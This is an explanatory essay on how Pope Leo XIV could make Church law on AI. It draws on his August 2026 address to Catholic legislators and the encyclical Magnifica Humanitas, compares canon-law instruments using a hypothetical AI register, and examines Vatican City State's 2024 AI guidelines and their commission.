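# How Pope Leo XIV might regulate the use of AI within the Catholic Church

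## The August 2026 address and the question it raised

Pope Leo XIV, who has led the Catholic Church since May 2025, is its highest lawmaker and teacher. On 21 August 2026 he urged a gathering of Catholic politicians to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in their own countries. A few days later The Pillar, an American Catholic news site, asked whether he would regulate it inside the Church. As of early December 2026 he had not made a Church-wide law on AI. A Vatican commission was working on guidelines, and its coordinator, Cardinal Michael Czerny, said it was only just getting started, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026).

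### The address to Catholic legislators

The International Catholic Legislators Network is an association for Christians who hold public office, many of them in parliaments. Cardinal Christoph Schönborn of Vienna and the British parliamentarian David Alton founded it in 2010, according to the Jesuit magazine *America*. The network offers its members religious formation, teaching by experts and contact with peers in other countries, according to its website, as quoted in *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers* (Arocho Esteves, 2026). Pope Francis received the network at an earlier audience, during its ninth conference, which dealt with religious freedom (Merlo, 2018, *Pope to legislators*).

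The seventeenth annual meeting took place in Rome from 20 to 23 August 2026, on the theme of human dignity and AI. Leo received the participants on the second day. He began by asking what people ought to do with a technology that lets them do so much, and he named the principles he thought should guide their answer. These principles come from Catholic social doctrine, the Church's teaching on politics, work and the economy. They are the dignity of every person, the common good, the universal destination of goods (the belief that God intends the earth's resources for everyone), subsidiarity (larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well) and solidarity.

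He then turned to the work of legislators. Their task is to guide innovation without hindering it, a thought for which he referred to a speech that Francis gave the same network in August 2021. Sound legislation, argued Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, should leave room for scientific and technical creativity while safeguarding fundamental rights. He gave it four more specific jobs:

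- to protect users from exploitation;
- to preserve personal privacy;
- to ensure transparency in the use of new technologies;
- to make sure that those technologies strengthen democratic institutions.

He said countries need independent oversight for this, which can work at local, national and international levels. He wanted that oversight to reveal the ethical assumptions behind AI systems, so that no single ideology or interest determines which values developers build into them.

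Much of the rest of the address consisted of warnings. Leo feared that poorer nations may come to depend on richer ones for the technology, and that this dependence could become a new vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". He saw "a subtle form of domination" today when algorithms determine which people are visible, when digital platforms shape public debate without answering to anyone, and when employers put the optimization of a system above the dignity of the people who work in it. He went into more detail about families. He said AI can harm them by reducing relationships to data and simulations and by flooding young people with content that distorts desire, and that the economic models around it can leave households insecure. He asked the legislators for policies that support marriage, help parents raise their children and give young people some confidence about the future.

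Leo was speaking to civil lawmakers. He announced no rule for the Church and did not discuss how dioceses, Vatican offices or Church courts use AI. He also did not propose a model statute or a particular kind of regulator, so anyone who wants to apply the speech to the Church has aims to work from but no draft text.

### The encyclical behind the speech

The speech's passages on regulation came from *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Leo's first encyclical, which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches. Catholics owe such teaching serious respect, but an encyclical does not ordinarily create or change canon law, the Church's internal law.

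Leo dated the letter 15 May 2026 and presented it in person ten days later in the Vatican's Synod Hall. CNS's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he told the audience AI "needs to be disarmed" and admitted that he had chosen a strong word to get attention. He also said that the Church has no technical answers to offer and does not want to displace experts. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke, saying that commercial and personal incentives influence developers and that AI laboratories need informed critics from outside. The letter has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). Catholic writers cite such documents by point number.

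Numbers 106 and 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) are in the third chapter, in a part headed "Responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI". *Magnifica Humanitas* lists in no. 106 what the governance of AI requires: "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users", and a political system that does not give up its responsibility. The requirements depend on one another. A law does little if only a system's operator can check whether the operator obeys it. Users cannot protect themselves or complain unless they know that a system is in use and roughly what it does. Oversight and informed users cannot make up for a legislature that leaves the whole matter to companies.

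The passage that Leo quoted from no. 107 concerns the values built into AI systems. Developers who train a model choose which requests it should refuse, which answers it should prefer and what counts as harm. Leo wanted people to discuss the ethical frameworks behind these choices openly and to judge those frameworks by "shared standards of social justice". This would require somebody to explain and defend the values built into a system, as well as to disclose that a text or a decision came from a machine.

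Governments and international bodies have taken these paragraphs as a contribution to public policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the encyclical in its international database of AI policies and summarises it as a call for regulation, independent oversight, public participation and cooperation between countries. But the letter also addresses the Church's own conduct. Its second chapter, on the principles of social doctrine, ends with a section headed "An examen for the Church". An examen is a prayerful self-examination in which people review what they have done and where they fell short. The heading alone makes it hard to argue that Leo meant the principles only for other people.

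### The Holy See, the city-state, the Curia and the dioceses

News reports often use "the Vatican" to refer to any of several institutions with different staff and rules. An AI rule for one of them may not apply to another.

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, and it signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors with states. The pope governs the worldwide Church through a set of offices called the Roman Curia, much like a national government's ministries. Its main departments, called dicasteries, include one for doctrine, one for bishops and one for worship. Czerny heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which works on poverty, migration and similar social questions. The commission he coordinates draws its members from several dicasteries and pontifical academies, and it first met on 17 June 2026, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission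 holds 1st meeting*.

Italy and the Holy See created Vatican City State, a territory of less than half a square kilometre in Rome, by treaty in 1929 so that the pope would not have to live as the subject of another state. It has its own civil laws, courts and administration, which runs the Vatican Museums and gardens and employs police officers and firefighters. The city-state is ahead of the rest of the Church on AI. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) described formal guidelines and monitoring structures already at work there. However, those guidelines concern a small local administration and do not apply to a parish priest in Chicago or Nairobi.

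A diocese is the part of the Church that a bishop governs, usually a geographical district. There are around 3,000 worldwide, and most consist of parishes, each with its own priest. Catholics also call a diocese a "local Church" or a "particular Church", which is why Czerny speaks of guidelines for local Churches. A bishop can make law for his own diocese, as long as it does not contradict the law the pope has made for everyone. In many countries the bishops also meet in a bishops' conference, which coordinates their work and can make binding rules on some subjects.

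Most Catholics deal with the Church through their diocese and seldom with Rome. They hear a homily on Sunday, read the parish newsletter, send a child to a Catholic school, or perhaps ask a Church court to decide whether a marriage was valid. An AI rule would have to apply in the dioceses to affect these activities. The pope can legislate for the whole Church, or bishops can make rules for their own dioceses, with or without guidance from the Curia.

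### From advice to legislators to law for the Church

The Pillar noted that Leo spoke to the politicians as a pastor but is also the lawmaker of the universal Church. If he believes that sound law should secure transparency about AI and protect the people it affects, the site argued, his advice might apply to the Church, which has its own body of law, as well as to states. The Pillar offered this as a possible reading. It reported no plans by Leo to act on it, and said he had not yet indicated any wish to revise the Church's universal law because of AI.

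The Pillar pointed to Vatican City as a small precedent. A decree that took effect there in January 2025 set out ethical principles and established a commission to propose AI laws, which the pope would formally approve. That project began before Leo's election, so it is weak evidence of his own intentions, though The Pillar thought it could serve as a test case for his larger role.

The case for Church-wide rules was mostly practical. Dioceses, especially in the United States, have begun to write their own AI policies, and in August 2026 Catholic Charities USA, the national organisation of diocesan charities, issued an ethics guide for its agencies. The site judged that some dioceses are probably waiting for Rome. They may want a common framework, or Rome's backing for decisions that some of their own people will dislike. The site expected general rules, if they come, to cover preaching,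 sacred images and hymns, the disclosure of AI use, staff and others who do not want to deal with AI, and the Church's marriage courts.

The argument is weak as a prediction, since a pope can ask states for a law without intending to pass one himself, but it is considerably stronger as a point about consistency. Several of the aims in the August address apply to the Church almost unchanged. Dioceses employ people, hold sensitive personal information, and publish texts that readers take to be the work of the bishop or priest who signed them. The aim of strengthening democratic institutions has no close counterpart, because Catholics do not elect their bishops or vote on canon law. Subsidiarity may even count against a single detailed code from Rome if bishops can handle most of the questions competently themselves. It would fit more easily with a short universal rule on a few points and local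 policies on the rest.

Other coverage in late August focused outside the Church, on governments and the technology industry. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV warns against AI eroding families and human dignity* led with the dangers to family life. In Fortune, Gioino (2026), *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, contrasted the speech with the Trump administration's wish to loosen AI rules. She quoted Christopher Hale, a political consultant who writes a newsletter about the pope. Hale saw no new position in the speech. In his view, popes tend to present the contents of a long encyclical piece by piece over weeks and months because so few people read the whole document. The address supports this view, since Leo cited numbered passages of *Magnifica Humanitas* almost throughout. This is a reason not to treat the speech as a signal of coming Church legislation, since any basis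 for such legislation in Leo's teaching was already there in May.

In June, Robert Hurley (2026) had asked a related question in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, an essay in America. He asked whether a Church with such a record was in a position to advise anyone on regulation. Hurley, who studies why organisations gain and lose trust, answered with a qualified yes, though he was not writing about the Church's own use of AI. He read the encyclical as holding that church leaders can govern well only together with the people they serve, and he noted that Leo thanked journalists for helping the Church to reform. He also approved of the absence of specific regulatory proposals, arguing that an institution in a time of change has to learn before it prescribes.

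His main example was the sexual abuse of children by priests. Many people inside the Church knew of cases, he wrote, but secrecy, obedience and deference to clergy, embedded in canon law and Church culture, kept the institution from learning until Boston Globe reporters exposed the abuse in 2002. He concluded that organisations need reality checks from outside, whether they are banks, AI companies or churches. For AI in the Church, this makes independent oversight the hardest requirement in no. 106 to meet. The pope or a bishop can create a disclosure rule just by signing it, but an independent supervisor would need freedom to criticise Church offices. The pope, who holds supreme legislative, executive and judicial power in the Church, would have to grant that freedom and then not interfere with it.

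## The legal forms a papal rule could take

Leo needs nobody's agreement to make a law for the Church. The main collection of Church laws is the *Code of Canon Law*, which John Paul II issued in 1983 and whose short numbered articles are called canons. Canon 331 gives the pope "supreme, full, immediate, and universal ordinary power in the Church", which he may always use freely. "Ordinary" means the power comes with his office, and "immediate" means he can reach a parish or a person without going through the local bishop. Canon 333 extends this power to every diocese, lets him choose whether to act alone or together with the bishops, and rules out any appeal against his decrees. It also describes papal power as protecting the power bishops hold in their own dioceses. A papal law on AI that left bishops nothing to decide would be hard to reconcile with that description, although no court could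 strike it down.

The legal form of a rule affects who must obey it, when it starts and how easily Rome can change it. This section compares the forms using a hypothetical rule that requires every Church office to keep a register of the AI systems it uses. Each entry might give the system's name and supplier, what the office uses it for, what personal information goes into it, and who in the office answers for it. Naming that person would serve accountability, which Leo XIV says in no. 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas* begins with being able to identify who must account for a decision.

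### Changing the Code itself

The most prominent form is an amendment to the Code of Canon Law. Popes usually amend it by *motu proprio*, a document that a pope issues on his own initiative.

Like any Church law, an amendment exists only once the legislator has promulgated, or formally published, it. Under canon 8 in the Vatican's text, a universal law normally appears in the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, the Holy See's official gazette, and takes effect three months after the issue's date. The pope can choose another place of publication or starting date. In August 2023 Francis rewrote canons 295 and 296, which govern Opus Dei and any similar body, and the changes took effect the day he published them, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis changes canon law on Opus Dei*.

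Changing a law without publishing the official text can cause trouble. In February 2025 the Holy See Press Office announced that Francis had amended the basic law of Vatican City State, but critics pointed out that no official text had appeared. The Catholic Herald described months of uncertainty about the city-state's president, whose appointment depended on the change. Leo later settled the matter with a motu proprio.

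As a canon, the register rule could be a single sentence requiring the head of every Church office to keep a register and show it to a superior on request. The duty should fall on the head of the office because canon 11 limits purely Church-made laws to people who were baptised in the Catholic Church or later joined it. A Lutheran bookkeeper in a diocesan office would not be bound by the canon, though the diocese could write the same duty into her contract.

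Breaking the rule might have milder effects than readers used to civil law would expect. Under canon 10, an act is void only if the law expressly says so, so a bishop's decree drafted with an unregistered chatbot would stay valid unless Leo wrote otherwise. He could add a penalty, which judges would have to interpret strictly under canon 18. Otherwise, enforcement would mostly mean that a superior notices the omission and orders the office to correct it. Vague drafting would weaken the rule further, because under canon 14 a law does not oblige where its meaning is doubtful. An office manager could reasonably doubt, for example, whether "AI systems" includes a spam filter.

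Leo has also changed the effect of a canon less formally, by rescript, a written reply that grants a request or permission. At an audience on 25 March 2026, he allowed the department for religious orders to authorise a local bishop to dismiss a monastery's major superior, a case that canon 699 had not covered. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum Ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) made this public two months later and mentioned that Francis had already favoured the idea. The Pillar's *Leo amends Francis amendment to monastery dismissal process* (2026) called it Leo's first major change to canon law. A rescript suits a narrow permission like this one, but it would be an odd way to impose a new duty on every Church office in the world.

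### The separate code for the Eastern Churches

Canon 1 restricts the Code to the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong. The Eastern Catholic Churches, such as the Ukrainian and the Maronite, accept the pope's authority but keep their own liturgies and follow a second code. Francis wrote in *New motu proprio on harmonizing codes of canon law* that each code has features that make it independent of the other, and mismatches between them could harm pastoral practice.

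A register rule in the Latin code alone would therefore apply, for example, to the Latin archdiocese in Chicago but not to the offices of a Ukrainian Catholic bishop in the same city. Leo could avoid this by amending both codes or by issuing a separate law addressed to both groups. He has already amended the Eastern code. On 29 August 2026, he changed two of its canons to specify that bishops meeting in synod can remove their patriarch for serious reasons if the pope assents (*Pope Leo XIV says Eastern synods can remove patriarchs for serious reasons*, Catholic World Report, 2026). The Vatican's *Motu Proprio* page lists his documents of this type up to 22 November 2026, and none has a title that mentions AI.

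### Decrees outside the Code

A pope can make law outside either code. Canon 29 in the Vatican's text treats a general decree, by which a legislator sets common rules for a community, as a law in the full sense. It must be promulgated, and it binds as strongly as a canon. A decree on registers could run to several pages, with definitions, deadlines and a model form, and a later pope could replace it without amending the Code.

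Leo could sign such a decree himself or let a dicastery do it. Dicasteries have only executive power, so canon 30 requires an express grant from the legislator for the particular case. Without one, a dicastery can still issue a *general executory decree*, which specifies how to apply an existing law. It binds everyone the law binds and has no force where it contradicts the law.

Leo could therefore put the duty to keep a register into a law and leave a dicastery to specify which software the register must cover, revising the list whenever the technology changes. He could more simply add the duty to the General Regulations of the Roman Curia or to the staff regulations, both dated 23 November 2025, but it would then apply only to the offices of the Curia and not to dioceses.

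### Instructions and guidelines

An instruction clarifies existing laws and explains how officials should carry them out. Canon 34 allows anyone with executive power to issue one, within the limits of their office. It binds the people responsible for executing the law, and it lapses if that law lapses. The canon requires no formal promulgation or waiting period. Officials have a duty to follow an instruction, and their superiors could correct them if they ignored it.

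An instruction on AI registers would be hard to base on existing law, because no canon deals with AI. The nearest support may be canon 392, which tells bishops to watch for abuses, especially in preaching, worship and the management of Church property. A dicastery could present the registers as a way to do this. Bishops and their officials would then have to make sure that offices kept registers, but a parish secretary would not have to keep one until her bishop or parish priest ordered it. A reluctant bishop could object that the dicastery had created a new duty while claiming to explain an old one. That objection would have some force, because under canon 34 an instruction cannot override the law it explains.

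Guidelines are the weakest form, and the only one a Vatican official has announced for AI in the Holy See and the dioceses, according to InfoVaticana's report on Czerny's commission. The canons on decrees and instructions do not mention guidelines. Any Church body can publish them for its own field, and they apply as advice from the day of publication. If guidelines recommended keeping a register, an office without one would not break any law. Its bishop might still ask why it had none, and a diocese that copied the recommendation into its staff handbook could discipline employees who ignored it.

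However, a document's title is an unreliable sign of its legal force. Under canon 33, binding executory decrees can appear in directories or "documents of another name". When the commission publishes its text, canon lawyers will look first at who approved it and which law it relies on.

### What bishops can do without Rome

A bishop can make AI law for his own diocese without waiting for a papal rule. Canon 391 gives him legislative, executive and judicial power there. He must make laws himself, and canon 135 forbids him to delegate this unless the law explicitly allows it. His deputy, the vicar general, therefore cannot issue a diocesan AI law. Such a law takes effect one month after promulgation unless it sets another date.

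A bishop who wanted registers could have a binding rule in his diocese within weeks. He could also enact the Vatican's future guidelines as diocesan law. His rule would apply only within the diocese, and compliance would be hard to check in some religious houses there, because canon 397 lets a bishop inspect communities of *pontifical right*, meaning religious orders that answer directly to Rome, only in cases the law specifies.

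Under canon 455, a bishops' conference can issue general decrees only where universal law provides for it or where the Holy See has given a special mandate, either on its own initiative or at the conference's request. A decree then needs the votes of at least two thirds of all members with a full vote, whether or not they attend. In a conference with 200 such members, 134 would have to vote for the register rule even if only 150 came to the meeting. Rome must review the text before the conference can promulgate it. If neither universal law nor a mandate gives the conference this power, each bishop keeps his own authority, and the conference cannot act in the name of all the bishops unless every one of them consents.

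*Complementary Norms*, an online collection kept by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), records a routine example of the procedure. In November 1999 the American bishops approved national rules on lay people whom a bishop formally installs in a ministry, and a Vatican department then granted its *recognitio*, the technical term for this review. The Code provides for conferences to make rules on that subject. No canon provides for them to regulate AI, so a binding national register would need a special mandate. Leo could give one to every conference at once, so that each country would settle the details but individual bishops would not decide whether to act.

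### Universal law or local rules

Even if the principles in Leo's advice to states apply to the Church, that alone is not a reason for the Church to apply them by law. In the encyclical's examen for the Church (nos. 86 to 89), Leo wants the principles applied "especially within its own structures". He asks there for a culture of transparency and accountability, regular assessments of how people exercise their ministry, and bodies in which ordinary Catholics genuinely take part in decisions, but not for the legal frameworks he wants from states. A bishop can introduce much of this without a new canon, so a universal law needs practical reasons of its own.

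A universal law would give dioceses the common framework that The Pillar thought some of them want. Software companies sell the same products to many dioceses, and a single diocese has little leverage to make them disclose what a product does with personal data. In no. 71 Leo describes these companies as the highest level of power in the digital world, because they have the expertise and the data, and they make the decisions. If every Church office had to record the same facts about a product, its supplier would have a stronger commercial reason to provide them. Universal law would also apply to religious orders and Vatican offices that no bishop can bind on his own.

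A papal law would also support bishops whose policies meet resistance. A bishop who introduces registers on his own authority may have to defend them to priests who see them as a sign of distrust. If the pope had made the law, the bishop could tell his priests that canon 392 obliges him to press for its observance. This would settle who has the authority to require registers, but it would not persuade anyone that they are useful, and offices that consider them pointless could easily keep them badly.

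Subsidiarity favours local decisions, and in no. 87 Leo makes it the guiding principle for governance in the Church. But he also says in no. 69 that the principle does not excuse higher authorities from acting, and that public intervention can enable smaller bodies to do their work. Although no. 69 is about the state, the same reasoning applies to Rome. A register would be consistent with subsidiarity because each diocese could still choose its own software, whereas a worldwide ban on chatbots in Catholic schools would remove that choice.

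A stronger objection to detailed law is that AI changes quickly. Leo warns in no. 98 that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. A canon that listed particular kinds of system would become outdated, and every amendment to the Code requires a papal act. A duty to record whatever AI an office uses would stay relevant longer, and a dicastery could keep the definitions current.

Dioceses also have very unequal means. A large American archdiocese employs lawyers and computer specialists, while a poor rural diocese may have only a few staff to do all the work. An office with few AI systems would have a shorter register to keep, which would lighten the burden somewhat. But someone would still have to work out which ordinary programs now contain AI, and small offices often lack the knowledge to do this. Leo could allow a starting period longer than three months and have a dicastery supply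 a list of common products that contain AI. He could also ask richer dioceses to help, in line with his call in no. 89 for the Church to share its resources.

These objections are weaker against a register than against most other AI rules, because offices would have to record what they do but would not be forbidden from doing anything. The objections are also a reason to make the register a minimum requirement and let stricter diocesan rules continue. Leo could do this under canon 20, by which a universal law leaves existing local laws in force unless it expressly provides otherwise.

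### Who would check the register

An AI register is of little use unless someone outside the office that keeps it also reads it, and the Code already provides some outside checks. A bishop must visit his whole diocese at least every five years, in person or through a deputy, and he may inspect Catholic institutions there. He also reports to the pope every five years on the state of the diocese. The metropolitan, the archbishop who presides over a group of neighbouring dioceses, watches over discipline in those dioceses and informs the pope of abuses, but has almost no power to correct the abuses. Rome could add AI registers to the diocesan visit and the five-yearly report without creating a new body.

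However, all of these inspectors belong to the hierarchy, and a bishop who inspects his own headquarters is checking people who work for him. This strengthens the objection that the Church lacks the independent oversight it asks of states.

In his June 2026 reply in *America*, Hurley offered evidence that the Church can learn. He compared Leo with John Paul II, whose first formal statement on the abuse of children came in 1993, eight years after the Doyle Report had described the problem as widespread. That statement treated abuse primarily as a sin and devoted a whole paragraph to condemning sensationalism in the media. In his encyclical, Leo speaks of the shame of sexual abuse and asks forgiveness for the Church's complicity in slavery. Hattrup (2026) collected these passages in *The apology and thank you in 'Magnifica Humanitas' (full quotes)*. Hurley also cited the Dallas Charter, the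 American bishops' 2002 child-protection agreement, which in his view transformed how the Church treats its youngest members. He concluded that this experience puts the Church in a unique position to advise on governing AI.

The reply convincingly defends Leo's right to speak about regulation. It is weaker evidence that the Church would police its own use of AI, because the reform in Hurley's main example followed a newspaper exposé. Hurley concedes much of this. He wrote that the controls that protect children require bishops to share power with priests, women religious and lay people, and that the Church has not yet fully accepted this. He recalled that Francis was criticised merely for letting women and lay people vote in a synod, a Church assembly that had until then centred on bishops.

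His argument that learning must come before prescription supports starting with guidelines, or with a trial in a few dioceses, before any universal law, and letting outsiders see the results. Leo could require dioceses to publish their registers, perhaps leaving out security software, and to let an outside auditor sample them. He could also let employees report omissions to someone other than their own superior. He or a later pope could revoke any of these measures. Publication would cost the least, and parishioners and journalists could then compare a diocese's register with the letters, images and chatbots they encounter.

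## The Vatican City State's AI guidelines as a model

Vatican City has had binding rules on AI since before Leo's election. Although they are called guidelines, the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, which is the city-state's legislature, enacted the *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) by decree. Cardinal Fernando Vérgez, then the commission's president, signed the decree on 16 December 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale* (Santoro, 2025) describes the guidelines as the first measure of their kind in Vatican legislation.

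### Whom the guidelines bind

The guidelines apply to the Governorate, the administration that runs the city-state. They cover its departments and scientific bodies, the state's courts, all Governorate employees, and the outside firms and professionals who bid for or carry out its contracts. The employees include museum staff, gardeners, rubbish collectors, firefighters, police officers, postal workers and the people who run the pharmacy, according to Catholic News Service's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place*. The guidelines also apply to the Governorate's work outside the walls, in certain properties protected by the 1929 treaty with Italy.

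The guidelines do not bind the Roman Curia, so they do not cover a press officer in a dicastery who drafts a statement with a chatbot. Article 1 limits the decree to what the Governorate itself does, although *La inteligencia artificial en el estado de la Ciudad del Vaticano* (Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames, 2025) says it also applies to activities related to the Holy See.

The guidelines define an AI system broadly, to include any automated system that works with some autonomy and infers from data how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording closely follows the European Union's AI Act. A spam filter that learns from examples would probably count, so a register based on this definition could be long even in a small office.

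### Principles and prohibitions

Article 3 requires everyone the guidelines cover to respect human dignity and the common good when they test, develop or use AI, and to act with ethical responsibility, transparency and proportionality. They must protect personal data, avoid discrimination, and consider care for creation and cost. Humans must keep the power to decide, and those covered must check how systems process data so that the results are correct and reliable.

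The guidelines do not define transparency. The Governorate of Vatican City State's English summary, *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, explains it as adopting systems that users can easily access and control, and making sure that automated decisions are clear.

Article 4 prohibits seven practices:

- drawing general conclusions about human beings that have discriminatory effects on a person;
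- subliminal manipulation that could harm people physically or psychologically;
- using systems that shut out people with disabilities;
- processing data in ways that create social inequality, degrade human dignity and violate fundamental principles;
- using AI to compromise the state's security or public order, or to encourage crime;
- using AI for purposes that conflict with the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the Governorate's proper work;
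- using AI in any way that conflicts with the rest of the guidelines.

Some of these prohibitions would be difficult to apply. The first might cover software that infers character from a person's face or ethnic origin, but the text gives no example. The last makes breaking any other rule a prohibited practice, so an employee who forgets to label an AI-generated picture has formally committed one. However, the guidelines contain no penalties, so the Governorate would have to deal with violations through its ordinary staff discipline or the terms of a supplier's contract.

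### Rules for each field of work

The most concrete rules are about health care. The city-state's health service may introduce AI to improve treatment and public hygiene, but it must tell patients about the systems it uses. The systems must not restrict a doctor's judgement, and the service must periodically check and update the systems and their data.

The Vatican Museums may use AI to conserve, manage and present their collections, but restorers who use it must follow internationally recognised methods. A separate article on copyright requires the label "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, on text, music, photographs, video, radio content and visual art that people make or reproduce with AI. It sets no minimum amount of AI use, so a photograph that an editor reproduced with AI assistance might carry the same label as one generated entirely by AI. The same article makes the Governorate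 the sole owner of the rights in anything created with AI on its territory and forbids uses that damage the honour or prestige of the pope, the Church or the state.

In administration, AI may shorten and simplify procedures, but only as support for the officials who carry them out. The official who makes a decision remains solely responsible for it. When the Governorate introduces AI into administrative procedures, the guidelines require one report beforehand on the expected impact of the rules and another on their actual effects six months after the rules start. A diocese could do the same for its larger purchases with little work, since an official would mostly need to write down what a system is for and later check whether it worked.

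The workplace article permits AI for staff training, safety and health protection, and managers keep their power to organise and direct staff. AI used in hiring must be transparent and must not discriminate between applicants or violate their dignity. Andrea Tripoli, a member of the city-state's AI commission, explained the worry about hiring in *From the Heart of the State* (2025), a quarterly newsletter of the Governorate of Vatican City State. He described recruiting software that Amazon abandoned because it had learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women.

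The article gives employees fewer rights than its language about dignity might suggest. It does not let them refuse to work with AI or entitle rejected applicants to an explanation. Antonino Intersimone, who directs the Governorate's telecommunications and information systems, wrote in the same newsletter that people must know when AI is influencing decisions about them. This is a generous reading. The guidelines require clear language in communications about AI and let people object to improper processing of their data, but they explicitly require informing the person affected only in health care.

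The guidelines contain almost no specific rules for police and security work. Article 13 only announces a separate regulation. Until that regulation exists, an officer who wants to use face recognition must rely on the general principles, the prohibitions and a clause that extends the data rules to biometric data, such as facial images and fingerprints.

### The courts clause

Article 12 is stricter than the articles on other fields. It allows AI systems only for organising and simplifying judicial work and for researching case law and legal scholarship. Only the magistrate may make decisions on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting any measure.

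A court clerk may therefore use AI to index a file, schedule hearings or find earlier judgments. It's less clear whether a clerk may use it to summarise a witness's testimony. A summary helps to organise the file, but if it leaves out a hesitation or a contradiction, the software has already partly assessed the evidence. The judge could avoid the problem by reading the full testimony and using the summary only to find passages in it. It's also unclear whether a judge who has reached a decision alone may have a chatbot write up the reasons. The judge could call this simplification, but writing the reasons also involves interpreting the law and evaluating the facts, which article 12 leaves to the judge.

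The word "magistrate" probably includes prosecutors. The title of a Vatican City State law on magistrates' pay, listed on the state's website, covers both the judges of the Tribunal and the office of the Promoter of Justice, the state prosecutor. If so, a prosecutor would have to decide personally whether the evidence justifies a charge. The guidelines do not list private defence lawyers among the people they bind, so article 12 does not stop a defence lawyer from filing a brief written by AI.

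These state courts try thefts and financial crimes and hear civil disputes. Church courts, including the marriage courts, are separate, and no equivalent clause covers them.

### The city-state AI commission

Article 14 creates a five-member commission chaired by the Secretary General, the Governorate's second-highest official. Two members come from the Legal Office, two from the telecommunications and information systems department, and one from the security and civil protection department. The President of the Governorate appoints the members for three years and may reappoint or replace them afterwards. Sister Raffaella Petrini, the current President, made the first appointments, according to the Governorate's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

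The commission drafts the laws and regulations that will implement the guidelines. It gives opinions on proposals to test or introduce AI systems, monitors the systems in use, and reports risks to the governing bodies. Every six months it writes a report on the effects of AI in the city-state.

The members have the practical knowledge for this work, since a lawyer can tell whether a contract protects personal data and a network engineer can tell where the data goes. But all five work for the administration whose systems they assess, and the President who runs that administration appoints them. Article 14 reserves no seat for an outside expert, a patient or a staff representative, and it does not require the commission to publish its reports. The commission therefore provides useful internal control, but not the independent oversight that Leo asks of states in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

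### How a city-state law is made

Leo issued a new Fundamental Law, the city-state's constitution, on 31 July 2026 (Leone XIV, *Legge Fondamentale dello Stato della Città del Vaticano*, 2026). It immediately replaced Francis's version of May 2023. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *Nota esplicativa* (2026) explains that the new law incorporates Leo's motu proprio of November 2025 on the presidency of the Pontifical Commission.

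The pope holds all legislative power in the state, but the Pontifical Commission normally exercises it. The pope appoints its members, cardinals and others, for five years. An AI law would usually go through these steps:

1. The AI commission prepares a draft, and the Governorate's Legal Office, the state's legal counsellors or other experts can help with it.
2. The Pontifical Commission discusses and approves the text. It may consult people from the Curia.
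3. The pope considers the approved text before its promulgation.

The last step is slightly looser than the formal approval The Pillar expected. The Fundamental Law requires laws to go to the pope for his "direct consideration", whereas budgets need his approval. The difference matters little in practice, because he can block any law or make one himself.

Only laws have to be sent to the pope. The Pontifical Commission can issue general regulations on subjects that do not require a law, and its president can issue decrees and ordinances to implement existing rules. Much of the detail on AI, such as a procedure for approving software, could therefore become binding without Leo reading it. In an emergency, the president can also issue a decree with the force of law, which lapses unless the Commission converts it into law within ninety days of publication.

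The president of the Pontifical Commission, the city-state's legislature, is also President of the Governorate, its executive, and appoints the AI commission. This allows the city-state to act quickly, but it leaves only the pope and the courts outside the administration to insist that it keep its promises.

### The laws promised for 2025

Article 15 of the guidelines gave the city-state twelve months from 1 January 2025 to adopt implementing laws and regulations. The Governorate of Vatican City State presented the guidelines as a "compass" for this later legislation.

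No such law or regulation was publicly known by early December 2026. In mid-September, the city-state's online list of general legislation included the new Fundamental Law and several decrees on public contracts, but the guidelines were the only AI measure among its recent entries. That month, the AI news page of the Governorate of Vatican City State reported conferences, a seminar in March and the appointment of the commission, but announced no AI law and none of the half-yearly reports. The Pillar still wrote of "eventual legislation" in August, almost eight months after the deadline. The Governorate may have issued unpublished internal instructions.

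The guidelines remain in force despite the missed deadline. The delay mainly affects fields where the guidelines depend on later rules. Policing is the clearest case, because without the security regulation the police have only general principles to follow.

The commission had met and begun its first practical tasks by the end of 2025, according to the newsletter. Staff could take courses at several levels, from basic terminology to hands-on practice with different language models. The Governorate also planned to evaluate AI systems that run on its own hardware, because it considers foreign companies' servers unacceptable for handling sensitive state data. Domenico Vetere, an engineer from its internet service, argued in the newsletter that many organisations can reasonably start with a commercial model, but that staff should not give it confidential documents.

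Nicolás Sans and colleagues praise the Vatican for its speed, noting that the decree took effect only fifteen days after it was signed, while the EU's AI Act was to become fully operative only in 2026. The comparison makes the Vatican look faster than it was, because the decree is a short statement of principles that postponed many of the details that take up most of the European act. Drafting those detailed rules has evidently taken much longer, even in a state with a single administration.

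### What would carry over to canon law

The Pillar had the city-state in mind as a test case, but so far it has been more useful for the wording of its guidelines than for evidence of their results. A useful test would show whether employees label AI content, how many proposals the commission rejects, and whether patients ask questions when the health service tells them about AI. The half-yearly reports may answer some of these questions, but they are not public.

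The legal connection between the city-state and the Church is also limited. Nicolás Sans and colleagues argue that canon law has primacy in the city-state and that the guidelines put Catholic social doctrine into legal form. If so, the guidelines' principles should suit the Church well, but the influence runs from the Church's law to the state's. A city-state decree does not become canon law just because the pope rules both. Leo's Fundamental Law expressly keeps the state and its legal system distinct from the Curia. He would have to enact any provision again for the Church, in one of the forms available to him there.

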